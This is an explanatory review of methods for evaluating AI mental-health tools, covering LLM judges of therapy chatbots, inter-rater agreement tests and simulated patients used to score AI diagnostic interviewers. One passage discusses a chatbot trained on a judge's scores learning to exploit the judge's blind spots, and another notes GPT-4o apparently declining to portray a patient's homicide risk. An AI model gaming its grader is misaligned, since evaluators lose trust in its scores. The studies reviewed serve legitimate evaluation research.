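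A fair way to set the human benchmark is to leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the AI judge with the remaining experts. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of this kind. Clinicians compared replies from a newly trained therapy model with those from the model it was built on. The AI judge did the same while playing 50 different patients, and the researchers combined the verdicts.

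On safety, the judge matched the clinicians' majority in 71.6% of cases, while a left-out clinician matched the others in 80.0%. On overall preference, leaving ties aside, the judge chose the new model every time. It scored 70.3% against the clinicians' 65.5%, but a program that always picked the new model would also have scored 70.3%.

Kappa shows this, because it is zero for a judge that always gives the same answer. Beikzadeh and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, on which the judge still does well, but the program that reads nothing would do equally well. The clinicians barely agreed with each other on overall preference (kappa = 0.048), so the safety result is more informative, and on safety the judge was worse than a clinician.

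Ratings that cluster at the top of a scale cause a milder version of the same problem. In *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students with psychology-related training and the model Gemini 3 rated 522 counselling sessions by three AI systems, scoring four aspects of each session from 1 to 5. The students gave the same score 74% of the time, and Gemini matched one student 79% of the time and the other 90%. But about 80% of all ratings were 4 or 5, which makes chance matches more likely. If two raters each gave 30% fives, 50% fours and 20% threes at random, they would match 38% of the time, compared with 20% if they used all five scores equally.

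Yang and colleagues rely mainly on a weighted form of kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. It was 0.675 between the two students, 0.770 between Gemini and one student, and 0.877 between Gemini and the other. Averaging can't explain why Gemini agreed more with each student than the students did with each other, since each comparison involves two individual raters.

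If Gemini's errors were independent of the students', these figures would imply that it made almost none. (Treating the kappas as correlations gives Gemini a reliability of 0.770 × 0.877 / 0.675, or about 1.00.) More likely, Gemini and the second student shared rating habits, such as how readily they gave a 5. Yang and colleagues note that Gemini's ratings followed the second student's style more closely.

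Gemini and both students ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gaps between their scores differed. The first student put Qwen3-Max 0.20 points ahead of TheraMind, and Gemini put it 0.47 ahead. Gemini's average difference from that student was close to zero because it scored one system higher than the student did and the other lower. Yang and colleagues sensibly describe the judge as a complement to human raters, not a replacement.

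### What judges get wrong

It is generous to assume that a judge and the chatbot it rates make independent errors, because they are often similar models with similar training and may overlook the same questions. *aipsy-judge* (2026) lists known biases of LLM judges, including preferences for text from their own model family, longer answers and answers in a particular position. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, Claude judged eight chatbots, including itself, and ranked itself fourth. This is mildly reassuring, although no human ranked the same conversations.

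Having one model play the patient and then judge the session is riskier still. The simulated patient may open up or report feeling better in response to whatever the model would rate as good therapy, and the judge may then take this improvement as evidence that the therapy was good. Huang and colleagues tested their judges on conversations in which o3-mini played every patient and was one of the therapists, and o3-mini was also a candidate judge. When they trained their chatbot, they avoided this overlap by using Gemma 3 as the patient and Claude as the judge. The trained chatbot kept its advantage when they switched to two other simulated patients.

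Small changes to the prompt can alter the scores. Adding the examples raised o3-mini's correlation with the practitioners from 0.28 to 0.57 on pacing but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.19 on eliciting feedback, leaving its average correlation unchanged at 0.43. Judges also seem to do badly with broad criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes an earlier study in which judges hardly agreed with human raters, and suggests that a ten-point scale and overly general criteria may have been the cause.

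Sometimes a language model's ranking is wrong. *PSI-Bench* (2026) cites work in which models' ratings of simulated patients contradicted experts' ratings. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and medical specialists compared the same pairs of answers to doctors' questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI tool was best, but not about the order of the others. Even when the researchers combined several models' judgments, the average correlation with the specialists was −0.067, about what random choices would give.

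Safety flags are a weak point of the *TherapyGym* judge. Huang and colleagues report that it caught 90% of the violations the practitioners had marked, but that figure is the average of the rates for three categories, one of which had only two violations, both caught. It caught 61 of the 71 violations overall (86%) and raised 68 flags that the practitioners had not. On whether the chatbot had failed to address a crisis, the judge's kappa with the practitioners works out at about 0.28. Many false alarms are acceptable if a clinician reviews each one, but they are more of a problem in training, where each one penalises the chatbot for a reply the practitioners thought was fine.

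### The case for using them anyway

LLM judges are more consistent than expert raters, cheaper, and able to score far more conversations. A judge applies the same rubric to the last transcript as to the first, and other researchers can rerun it. Huang and colleagues used one to score 17,920 conversations for about $576, or roughly three cents each. If a clinician needed 15 minutes per conversation, the same work would take 4,480 hours, which is more than two years of full-time rating. Training a chatbot with a score for every practice conversation would not be feasible if experts had to do the scoring.

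The best evidence for the *TherapyGym* judge is that human raters also saw improvement in a chatbot that learned only from the judge's scores. The two practitioners didn't know which version they were rating, and their average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57 after training, almost exactly as the judge's did. Both are among the paper's authors, but an outside clinician who rated 20 of the sessions saw a similar improvement, from 0.19 to 0.69. If the judge had been measuring something irrelevant to the CTRS, the human ratings would not have risen so much.

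The chatbot's scores don't establish whether it became a good therapist. Huang and colleagues also ran the judge on 133 sessions led by human counsellors, which other researchers had already labelled as high or low quality. Given one high-quality and one low-quality session, the judge would score the high-quality one higher about 93% of the time. But on the nine skills used in training, the high-quality human sessions averaged only 0.42, well below the trained chatbot's 0.59. This is probably because the counsellors were practising motivational interviewing, a different method, and had little reason to set a CBT agenda or assign homework. A high CTRS score shows that a session looks like skilled CBT, and a judge trained on the scale can't measure anything beyond that.

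Training on a judge's scores also rewards the chatbot for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested a crude form of this by inserting CBT terms into 320 existing sessions. The number of such terms more than tripled and the average score fell slightly, so adding jargon alone doesn't raise the judge's scores. As they note, this doesn't rule out subtler tricks. Before training, the judge and the practitioners flagged safety violations at the same average rate of 38%. Afterwards, the judge's rate was 13% and the practitioners' was 20%. With only 20 conversations per version, the gap could be chance, but we would also expect it if the chatbot had learned to avoid the faults that the judge detects.

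It is sensible to keep some human raters and a second judge out of training and use them only for the final test. Researchers can also test the judge by planting known errors. When Huang and colleagues inserted medical advice into 30 conversations, the judge flagged all 30 and raised no false alarms on the originals. Averaging several judges helps less than one might hope. The paper *aipsy-judge* argues that averaging is the wrong response when one judge regularly passes dangerous replies, because the disagreement is systematic rather than random.

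### Statistical tests for replacing a rater

A developer can't decide from a correlation of 0.56 whether to replace the human rater, because there is no agreed pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each rater in turn and counts how often the model is at least as close to the remaining raters as that rater is, and how often the reverse is true. The model beats that rater if its count is significantly higher, after an allowance for the greater cost of human work. It passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

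This version works only if the same people rate all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10% and there is enough data to rule out a larger increase. For example, if alpha among the humans is 0.50, it can fall no lower than 0.45 for the judge to pass.

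Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 sets of ratings of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% if each used the prompt that suited it best. The task mattered more than the model. On a set of texts about loneliness, alpha among the human raters was 0.90, and replacing one of them with even the best model reduced it to 0.61. Success on one task is therefore poor evidence that a judge will do well on another.

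The current *TherapyGym* data are insufficient for either test of its judge, since no conversation has more than two raters. Jafari and colleagues used three psychiatrists, which is enough, but the psychiatrists agreed too little. Omar and colleagues found that a judge answering at random can start to pass when the human raters' alpha is below 0.1, and they recommend a minimum of 0.2. The psychiatrists' alpha was below 0.1 on six of the eight factors.

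Passing doesn't prove a judge right, because the test can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human raters. Passing can also hide a minority view. On conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they tested each demographic group separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Similarly, a judge could pass among psychiatrists by rating as most of them do, even if its ratings didn't reflect an objection such as Psychiatrist C's to replies without a disclaimer.

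## How do simulated patients make an interview measurable?

The actor in the Mannheim videos improvised, so three psychiatrists had to spend hours on each video working out the right answers afterwards. Medical schools usually write the case first, then train an actor, known as a standardized patient, to present the same opening complaint, history and manner to every student and give the same answer when asked about alcohol. The examiners therefore know that the case includes a drinking problem, and if one student discovers it and another misses it, the difference comes from the students.

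A simulated patient is a language model that answers questions based on a hidden profile. Researchers write the profile, have an AI interviewer question the patient, and then compare the interviewer's report with the profile. The simulated patient can do hundreds of interviews in a week, whereas actors are expensive and could not do that many.

The method only works if the patient keeps to the same facts whoever is asking. A language model may agree with a leading question or make up a sister. *PsyInterviewee* (2026) therefore examines whether a simulator preserves the facts in its profile when interviewers use different strategies. (Whether such patients behave like real people is a separate matter, since the usual ratings only show that a transcript looks plausible to a rater, as *The Average Patient* (2026) points out.)

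### A patient with an answer sheet

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *PSYCHE*, turned this idea into a score for AI interviewers. The evaluator chooses a diagnosis, an age and a sex, and GPT-4o writes the patient in three steps, each building on the one before:

1. a medical record, with the main complaint, symptoms, stressors, family history and any suicidal thoughts or plans;
2. a life story, which gives the patient something to talk about;
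3. instructions on behaviour, such as mood, amount of speech and insight into the illness. These follow the mental status examination, a psychiatrist's record of how a patient looks, speaks and thinks during the interview.

The researchers set some values themselves, because GPT-4o tended to give depressed patients a low or moderate risk of suicide. They also had to make the patient less helpful. The prototype patient organised its symptoms neatly, used technical terms and talked at length even when its profile specified few words. In the final instructions, the researchers ask for vague, everyday language, and for answers of about one to three words when the patient is meant to have reduced speech.

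After the interview, the researchers ask the interviewer about one item at a time ("What is the patient's mood?") and mark the answers against the profile. Suicidal thoughts and other dangers have a weight of 5, observed behaviour 2, and the patient's own account of things like triggers 1. Some near misses earn partial marks, but an interviewer who underestimates the risk of self-harm or homicide gets no marks for that item.

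Ten psychiatrists who had not helped develop *PSYCHE* checked the simulated patients. Each interviewed seven patients, one per disorder, and judged whether the patient had appropriately conveyed each of 24 items from its profile. On average, 93% of these judgments were favourable.

A written profile can only serve as ground truth if the simulated patient portrays it accurately, and one of the exceptions shows how scoring can otherwise go wrong. The bipolar patient's profile specified a high risk of homicide, but all ten psychiatrists judged that the patient hadn't conveyed it. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's policies prevented it from playing the part. An AI interviewer that asked about violence, heard nothing alarming and reported a low risk would have scored zero on one of the most heavily weighted items, even though it had accurately reported what the patient said.

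The ten psychiatrists validated only the patients. A single psychiatrist, also one of the paper's lead authors, checked the automatic scores by grading 20 interviews with a depressed patient. The two sets of grades correlated at 0.85, but the psychiatrist used nearly the same rubric with the same weights, so the correlation mainly shows that the software applies the rubric much as a person would. The same psychiatrist also rated the interviews on a separate scale of general interview quality, where the correlation was 0.64.

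When Lee and colleagues tried other weights, the correlation with the psychiatrist's grades stayed between 0.78 and 0.94. They reasonably take this as evidence that the method is robust. It also means that the correlation doesn't help decide whether suicidal thoughts should count five times as much as a stressor, which is a clinical judgment.

### One fact per question

When GPT-4o plays a *PSYCHE* patient, its instructions contain the entire profile, and only those instructions stop it from mentioning a manic episode when asked about work. If it mentions one anyway, the interviewer gets credit for a fact it never asked about. Shin and colleagues designed *DIPSY* (November 2026) to prevent this.

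The 345 simulated patients come from 115 profiles, five for each of 23 disorders. Each profile meets the full DSM-5 criteria for its disorder and was assigned to three imaginary people with different backgrounds, stressful life events and levels of severity. Before any interview, a model wrote down how each patient would describe each symptom in everyday words.

One symptom becomes the patient's opening complaint. Experts had excluded 25 of the database's 84 symptoms as opening complaints because people rarely see a doctor about them. One of these is the inflated self-esteem of mania, so a simulated bipolar patient doesn't open with it, just as the woman with the online shop didn't.

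The patient then produces each answer in two stages. First, a model reads the question alongside the whole profile and picks the one item that the question is about, or "none". Second, the model writes the reply using only that item, some basic details about the patient and the conversation so far, so it can't reveal the manic episode unless the question is about it. If nothing in the profile matches the question, the patient says that it isn't sure or hasn't noticed anything like that. The researchers can therefore trace every new fact to the question that elicited it.

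The interviewer has up to 20 turns. On each turn, it lists the diagnoses it still considers plausible, then either asks about one thing or stops and gives a final diagnosis.

### Scoring a single turn

To mark the interviewer's list, *DIPSY* needs to know which diagnoses are reasonable given what the patient has said so far. A judge model records the symptoms that the patient has confirmed or denied, and fixed rules then sort the disorders:

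- if the patient has denied a symptom that a disorder requires, the disorder is out;
- if the patient has confirmed enough of the required symptoms, support for the disorder is high;
- if the patient has confirmed at least one required symptom but not enough, support is moderate;
- if the patient has confirmed only optional symptoms, support is low.

The reference set consists of the disorders at the highest level of support that any disorder has reached, plus the patient's true disorder.

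Suppose that after four questions the reference set contains major depression, persistent depressive disorder and bipolar II disorder (the form with milder highs). The interviewer lists major depression and generalized anxiety disorder. Then:

precision = correct diagnoses listed / all diagnoses listed = 1/2 = 0.5

recall = correct diagnoses listed / diagnoses in the reference set = 1/3 ≈ 0.33

Jaccard overlap = diagnoses in both / diagnoses in either = 1/4 = 0.25

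Precision falls when the interviewer keeps diagnoses that the evidence doesn't support, and recall falls when it drops plausible ones too early. Either error lowers the Jaccard overlap.

Always adding the true disorder to the reference set makes part of the score depend on something the interviewer has no way of knowing. Suppose two patients have given identical answers, which strongly support major depression and no other disorder. One has major depression, and the other has bipolar II disorder but hasn't yet been asked about periods of high energy. The reference set is {depression} for the first patient and {depression, bipolar II} for the second. An interviewer that lists only depression gets a Jaccard overlap of 1 with the first patient and 0.5 with the second, while a more cautious interviewer that lists both disorders gets 0.5 and 1.

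*DIPSY* also scores each question. It takes the symptoms the question targets and multiplies the share that are relevant by the share the patient hasn't already confirmed or denied. A symptom is relevant if it distinguishes between the disorders on the interviewer's own list, or if one of them requires it. With depression and bipolar disorder on the list, "Was there a time when you hardly needed sleep?" should score 1 the first time and 0 if the interviewer repeats it after a clear answer.

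If the list contains only depression, however, the same question scores 0 even the first time. Shin and colleagues deliberately use the interviewer's own list, so that a model with the wrong hypotheses can still score points for testing them well. But sometimes the best question is about a disorder that nobody has considered yet. "How long have you felt like this?" also seems to score 0, because it either targets no symptom or returns to one the patient has already confirmed. Yet an interviewer has to ask it, because most diagnoses require a minimum duration.

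A final measure, evidence sufficiency, is the proportion of the requirements for the chosen diagnosis that the interviewer established, whether or not that diagnosis is correct.

### Similar accuracy, different interviews

These are the average results for five AI interviewers when GPT-5.6 Terra played the patients and acted as judge:

| Interviewer | Correct diagnosis | Turns | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Question score | Evidence sufficiency |
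|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 8.4 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 15.1 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 7.3 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 11.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.4% | 19.4 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

The top three are within five percentage points of each other, which could easily be chance with 345 patients. Yet GPT-5.4 took about twice as many turns as Gemini, and the extra questions brought in slightly more evidence but no clear gain in accuracy. In one interview with an anxious patient, GPT-5.4's list matched the reference set from turn 5 onwards, but it kept asking questions until it had used all 20 turns.

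These results don't establish that Gemini is the better interviewer, because no *DIPSY* patient has a second disorder. An interviewer that stops as soon as it has found one therefore misses nothing. In a real clinic, some of GPT-5.4's extra questions might have revealed a second disorder, such as a drinking problem.

The length of an interview also depends on the patient. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played the patients instead, GPT-5.4's average fell from 15.1 turns to 10.6, possibly because Gemini's patients gave longer answers (about 60 words against 40). The five interviewers ranked in the same order on length, Jaccard overlap and question score with either set of patients, so the comparison between them is more robust than any single figure. In both set-ups, though, the same model acted as patient and judge, which carries risks.

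Some of the wrong diagnoses had plenty of supporting evidence. In 30% of Llama's interviews and 19% of Qwen's, the final diagnosis was wrong but its evidence sufficiency was at least 0.5. In one of these, Qwen was interviewing a patient with bipolar II disorder and had narrowed its list to major depression by turn 7. Two turns later, the patient described taking on extra work and messaging people unprompted with ideas. Qwen kept confirming depression, diagnosed it, and got an evidence sufficiency of 1.00. The woman's doctor would have made the same mistake by asking thoroughly about her low mood but not about the online shop.

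Shin and colleagues also compared their scores with ratings by two psychiatrists, who judged 397 lists of diagnoses and 351 questions from 46 interviews. The Jaccard overlap correlated at 0.43 with the ratings of the lists, and the question score at 0.46 with the ratings of the questions.

Disagreement between the psychiatrists can't explain why these correlations aren't higher. Their ICCs of 0.63 and 0.77 imply that a perfect measure of what they were rating would have correlated with their average at about 0.88 for the lists and 0.93 for the questions. The rating instructions also followed the definitions of the scores closely, which should have raised the correlations. The scores seem to capture some of what psychiatrists look for but miss a good deal more, perhaps partly because of the rules about true disorders and duration.

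The scores still have some value. The Jaccard overlap hardly correlated with the ratings of the questions (0.07), and the question score hardly correlated with the ratings of the lists (0.06), so the two scores do measure different skills. Random errors also cancel out over hundreds of interviews, though I would not trust either score for a single turn. Averaging does not remove errors that always favour the same kind of interviewer.

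### Patients from hospital records

Textbook profiles are tidier than most patients. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds its simulated patients from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records from six medical centres. The records cover 76 disorders, and 308 of the patients had more than one. The records also supply the ground truth, which is a little less certain than an invented diagnosis that is correct by definition, because a hospital can misdiagnose a patient. Two psychiatrists reviewed each record to reduce that risk.

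Each simulated patient in *MentalHospital* recalls one topic at a time and follows separate instructions on how to present itself. Compared with simply giving a model the record, this design raised the share of recorded evidence that the patient covered from 72% to 89% and cut unsupported statements from 7.8% to 3.1%.

The interview score is the share of facts in the record that the interviewer recovers. GPT-5.5 recovered 85% of the facts about the main complaint but only 56% of those about mental status, such as hallucinations. The other four models in this comparison showed the same pattern. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 44% and 13%.

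We would expect this from an interviewer that follows the patient's story and doesn't look for what the patient leaves out. Patients come in wanting to talk about their complaint. They are less likely to mention that they hear a voice, and they may not realise that their speech is hard to follow.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. Psychiatrists complete much of the mental status examination by watching, and observations that nobody puts into words may not count as recovered facts. The order was reversed in GPT-5.5's written notes, which covered 66% of the mental status facts and 55% of the complaint. The model may have picked up more than its questions suggested, but some of the matches may also be guesses, since this measure counts facts that match the record and deducts nothing for false ones.

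Yang and colleagues report that the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, trailed human experts by 37 percentage points on average, and the figures for GPT-5.5 imply a gap of 36. Most of that gap has little to do with interviewing, because the average also includes medical examinations. The experts requested 92% of the examinations in the record, and GPT-5.5 requested 23%. In the interview, the experts recovered 82% of the facts and GPT-5.5 recovered 69%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, so this 13-point gap may already be smaller.

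### Can a person find the answer?

If a skilled human can't work out what is wrong with a simulated patient, we learn very little from an AI system's failure to do so. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* describes a direct check for this. Its method for creating patients, PsyCPG, turns a clinical case into a list of facts and attaches a rule to each. Depending on the rule, the patient volunteers the fact, mentions it when the topic comes up, reveals it only in answer to a direct question, or holds it back at first because it is sensitive. These rules are only instructions, so the model can break them more easily than a *DIPSY* patient could. But they make it possible to simulate someone who brings up tiredness unprompted and avoids talking about money.

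Two psychology experts interviewed 30 PsyCPG patients. They also interviewed simpler versions of the same 30, in which the model received only the case and an instruction to play the patient. Neither expert saw both versions of a case, and both wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the source material. Their first diagnosis was right for 29 of the PsyCPG patients and 24 of the simpler ones.

This is a stronger test than the one for *PSYCHE*, where the psychiatrists saw the intended answers before judging whether the patient had conveyed them. The PsyCPG patients gave away less even though they were easier to diagnose. The experts complained of excessive disclosure in 3 of the PsyCPG interviews and 11 of the others.

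The researchers then used these patients to test PsyCIDRA, an AI system in two parts. One part conducts the interview, with a private notepad, 60 short guides written by experts and access to ICD-11. The other reads only the transcript and makes the diagnosis. The researchers compared each part with a plainly prompted version of the same model. On the 53 cases they used during development, with GPT-5.6 Terra, the first diagnosis was correct this often:

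| | Plain diagnoser | PsyCIDRA diagnoser |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain interviewer** | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| **PsyCIDRA interviewer** | 83.0% | 83.0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the interviewing, although with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the new diagnoser made more difference than the new interviewer. Simulated patients suit this comparison because both interviewers can question the same patient afresh, which is impossible with a real patient.

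On 81 new cases, PsyCIDRA was right in 49 (60.5%) and the plain system in 42 (51.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Both did worse than on the development cases, probably in part because the new cases were more varied. More than half fell outside the anxiety, obsessive–compulsive and mood disorders, compared with 9 of the original 53.

Finally, the two systems interviewed 101 adult volunteers in Iran. There was no profile to check the systems' conclusions against, so two psychologists read each transcript and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's conclusion matched theirs for 39 of its 49 volunteers (79.6%), and the plain system's matched for 34 of its 52 (65.4%). When the psychologists proposed a diagnosis, PsyCIDRA's shortlist included it in 18 of 20 cases and the plain system's in 19 of 23.

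The advantage was in the same direction with real people, which is encouraging, although the psychologists rated PsyCIDRA's diagnostic questioning slightly below the plain system's (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). But this test can't detect missed facts, because the psychologists knew only what was in the transcript. With a written profile, the researchers could have counted what each system failed to ask.

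### Patients who hide things

The simulated patients described so far may be vague or reticent, but they don't set out to mislead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated patients who do in *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework*. They started from recorded interviews with real people and added instructions to conceal or exaggerate symptoms. These instructions can vary by topic, so a patient might speak freely about sleep and play down everything else.

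The patient model tracks its own trust and stress, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Empathy from the interviewer raises trust, and pressure raises stress. As stress rises, the patient becomes more evasive and contradicts itself more often. The interviewer keeps a running suspicion score. When the score passes a threshold, the interviewer stops working through its form and asks questions to check whether the patient's story is consistent.

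Zhang and colleagues compared this suspicious interviewer with one that simply went through the form. They report that the suspicious interviewer led to the correct condition in 86.8% of cases, against 79.9% for the other, and to the correct severity in 76.2%, against 50.3%. These figures don't match the paper's other results. The results for individual conditions imply that about 131 of 189 patients (69%) were assigned the correct condition, and those for severity imply about 67%. The suspicious interviewer may still be better, but it also reasoned before each question and the other didn't, so suspicion may not be the cause.

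The researchers then compared the suspicion score with ratings from people with a background in psychology or psychiatry, who judged short excerpts for signs of dishonesty. The correlation was weak, at 0.29. Yet when the ratings were reduced to "reliable" and "unreliable", the system gave the unreliable excerpt the higher suspicion score in 94.5% of pairs containing one of each. These results are hard to reconcile, but they could both occur if nearly all the excerpts fell into one category. The 94.5% would then depend on very few examples from the other category.

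Even professionals are not very good at spotting lies, so human suspicion is a poor standard. The patient's profile is a much better one because it records what, if anything, the patient is concealing. An evaluator could use it to count how often the interviewer detects concealment and, just as importantly, how often it suspects an honest patient. Half of the 50 patients in the evaluation sample were honest, which would be enough for a first estimate.

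### What a correct diagnosis proves

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.9% on *DIPSY*, which means it identified the disorder that somebody wrote into the profile, under the manual's rules, for about three in four simulated patients. We can't infer from this that it would correctly diagnose three in four people at a clinic.

The profiles leave out patients psychiatrists disagree about, such as those with several disorders or borderline symptoms. Comparing the 75.9% with the kappa of 0.28 for depression in the DSM-5 field trials therefore doesn't show that the model diagnoses better than the clinicians.

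Shin and colleagues take the patients' symptoms, the reference sets and the definition of a useful question from the same database of DSM-5 criteria. If those criteria separate depression from bipolar II disorder in the wrong place, a model can get full marks by reproducing the mistake, and a psychiatrist would lose marks for correcting it.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. Llama often failed to find a textbook disorder in a simulated patient who answered every relevant question, and there is little reason to expect it to do better with someone who is frightened or ashamed.

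The scores for recovering facts also don't measure how the interviewer treats the patient. One *MentalHospital* patient said that they were always anxious and sometimes heard strange sounds. GPT-5.5 immediately asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B said how frightening that must be and invited the patient to say more. GPT-5.5 recovered 90% of the facts but got 1 out of 5 for empathy from an automated rater, while Qwen3-14B recovered 7.5% and got 4. Zhang's patients would have trusted GPT-5.5 less after a few questions like that, but *DIPSY* doesn't simulate trust, so its patients would have answered the next question just as fully.

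## Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

An AI interviewer that does well with simulated patients may still do badly in a clinic if the simulated patients are easier to interview or all have the same symptoms. There is now good evidence of both problems. Simulated patients tend to report every symptom on the list, explain themselves at length and cheer up after a few exchanges. Tests with simulated patients can show that one interviewer is much better than another, but they exaggerate the difference.

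### Two people who score 15

Suppose two people each score 15 out of 27 on the PHQ-9. One has five of the nine problems nearly every day and doesn't have the other four at all (5 × 3 = 15). The other has seven problems, including those five, on more than half the days, and an eighth on several days (7 × 2 + 1 = 15). The differences between their answers to each item add up to 10 points. An interviewer who reported only that both had moderately severe depression would miss most of what distinguishes them.

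*The Average Patient* measures variety by averaging this distance over many pairs of people with the same total score. Without matching on the total, a group of very severely depressed people would look uniform because nearly all their answers are near the maximum.

The researchers had 17 language models fill in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, as patients. In the basic version, a single line told the model how severe its depression was. They compared the answers with those of 41,714 adults in a US health survey. At total scores from 15 to 24, two forms from the same model differed 3.0 to 8.6 times less than two from real people. The models reported all eight symptoms other than thoughts of death or self-harm, the ninth item, in at least 99% of their forms, whereas 47 to 62% of real respondents with the same totals did. The researchers also tested questionnaires on anxiety, obsessive–compulsive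 symptoms, eating disorders and other problems. Wherever they had enough data for a comparison, the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real respondents.

The models also varied 3.2 to 8.2 times less than 2,359 older adults in rural China who were entering a depression trial. These patients may be a better comparison than the national survey respondents, most of whom aren't psychiatric patients. They were even less likely than survey respondents with the same totals to report all nine symptoms (2.5% against 5.0%).

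### Why the answers are so alike

The researchers suggest that a model gives each item the answer typical for the severity in its instructions. For moderate depression, that would be "more than half the days", which scores 2. Nine 2s make 18, and the models' median total was 17. For severe depression, nine 3s make 27, and the median was 25. This explanation fits mild depression less well, since nine 1s make 9 but the median was 12.

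These totals are mostly too high for the label, since the PHQ-9 counts 5 to 9 as mild and 10 to 14 as moderate. A model may reasonably take "mild depression" to mean a diagnosis, for which 10 is the usual threshold. But that can't fully explain the high scores, because when the researchers gave two models only a description of mild effects on daily life, without the word "depression", both still scored above the mild range at least 94% of the time.

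The models don't say yes to everything. On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, they reported fainting spells in 21% of cases, while real respondents with the same total scores reported them in 76%. People don't usually associate fainting with the condition, so the average patient the models simulate doesn't have it.

Simulated patients can differ from one another only if their instructions differ or if the model answers the same instructions differently each time. The researchers express this as a limit:

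variety in the answers ≤ information in the instructions + randomness in the individual answers

A choice among four severities provides at most 2 bits of information. The nine answers could add more, but each had only 0.29 to 0.73 bits of randomness on average, or about 2.6 to 6.6 bits for the whole form. This amounts to choosing among at most 6 to 97 equally likely forms, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 by the same calculation for real people with the same totals.

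Longer instructions raise the limit on how varied the answers can be, but they do not necessarily make the answers more varied. The researchers also used 400 client descriptions from a published counselling simulator, which contained enough information for every client to answer differently. Only 43 to 68% of the models' answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% for real respondents with the same totals.

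### People who were only pretending

*The Average Patient* also includes a comparison with people who imitated patients. In an earlier study, university students completed a questionnaire about 20 post-traumatic symptoms. Sixty-nine of them had suffered a physical or psychological injury. Another 39 had not, but the researchers asked them to imagine that claiming one would earn them a tuition discount and that nobody would discover the lie.

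The pretenders answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference small enough to be chance. The models playing injured students gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often as the real ones. A statistical classifier could distinguish 16 of the 17 models from the injured students, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing the pretenders from them.

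This is a small study of one kind of symptom, and the classifier had only 14 to 24 injured students to compare with each model, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students may also have drawn on their own bad nights and worries, which would make their mixture of answers realistic without any skill at acting. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any imitation of a patient would be as uniform as the models' imitations.

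### What uniform patients do to a score

To see how this affects evaluation, the researchers built a simple AI interviewer. It asked one fixed question about each of the nine PHQ-9 topics, and another model then rated the symptoms from the transcript. The instructions for some simulated patients gave only a severity level. Others included a real survey respondent's nine answers as private background, which the simulated patient had to express in its own words.

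The system put 20 to 26% of the severity-only patients in the right severity range, depending on which model played them, and 42 to 61% of those with a real profile. It rated virtually all the severity-only patients labelled mild, moderate or moderately severe above their range, so nearly all its correct ratings in that group were for severe patients. If the four severities are equally common, a system that called every patient severe would score 25%.

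The low score comes mainly from a faulty answer key. If a patient labeled "mild" describes eight symptoms in detail, an interviewer who reports more than mild depression has understood the patient correctly. Five graduate students who read 64 of the transcripts reached similar conclusions, placing 35% of the severity-only patients and 56% of the others in the range given by the answer key.

Patients who have every symptom also can't show whether an interviewer recognises when one is absent. Patients with a real profile lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, and the system was right about 96 to 98% of symptoms. A system that always answered "present" would have scored 81%. Among the severity-only patients, at most 0.3% of symptoms were absent, so both systems would have scored nearly 100%. Recognising absent symptoms could matter a great deal in practice, because a clinician who wrongly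 records poor appetite or slowed movement may choose a different treatment.

Some simulators have this problem less than others. *DIPSY*'s patients don't confirm symptoms outside their profiles, so they test whether an interviewer can rule something out. Twelve detailed personas written with clinical psychologists also did better than the one-line instructions when ranked by the interviewer's severity ratings, which put them in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.95). But even those personas gave less varied questionnaire answers than real people.

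### Too talkative and too quick to improve

Patients also differ in how they talk. *PSI-Bench* compares conversations with simulated depressed patients to conversations with human ones, using seven models in each of two published frameworks, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. PATIENT-Ψ gives the patient a structured set of beliefs, thoughts and emotions drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy. In Roleplay-doh, experts write principles for how the patient should behave, and the system checks each reply against them.

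Messages from real people averaged 18 words, while those from simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the model and framework. Nearly every simulated message expressed a clear emotion, whereas roughly 30 to 50% of the human messages were emotionally neutral at any point in the conversations. More than 40% of the people remained stuck in the same account of their problem throughout the first 16 turns. Simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn and soon sounded positive and insightful.

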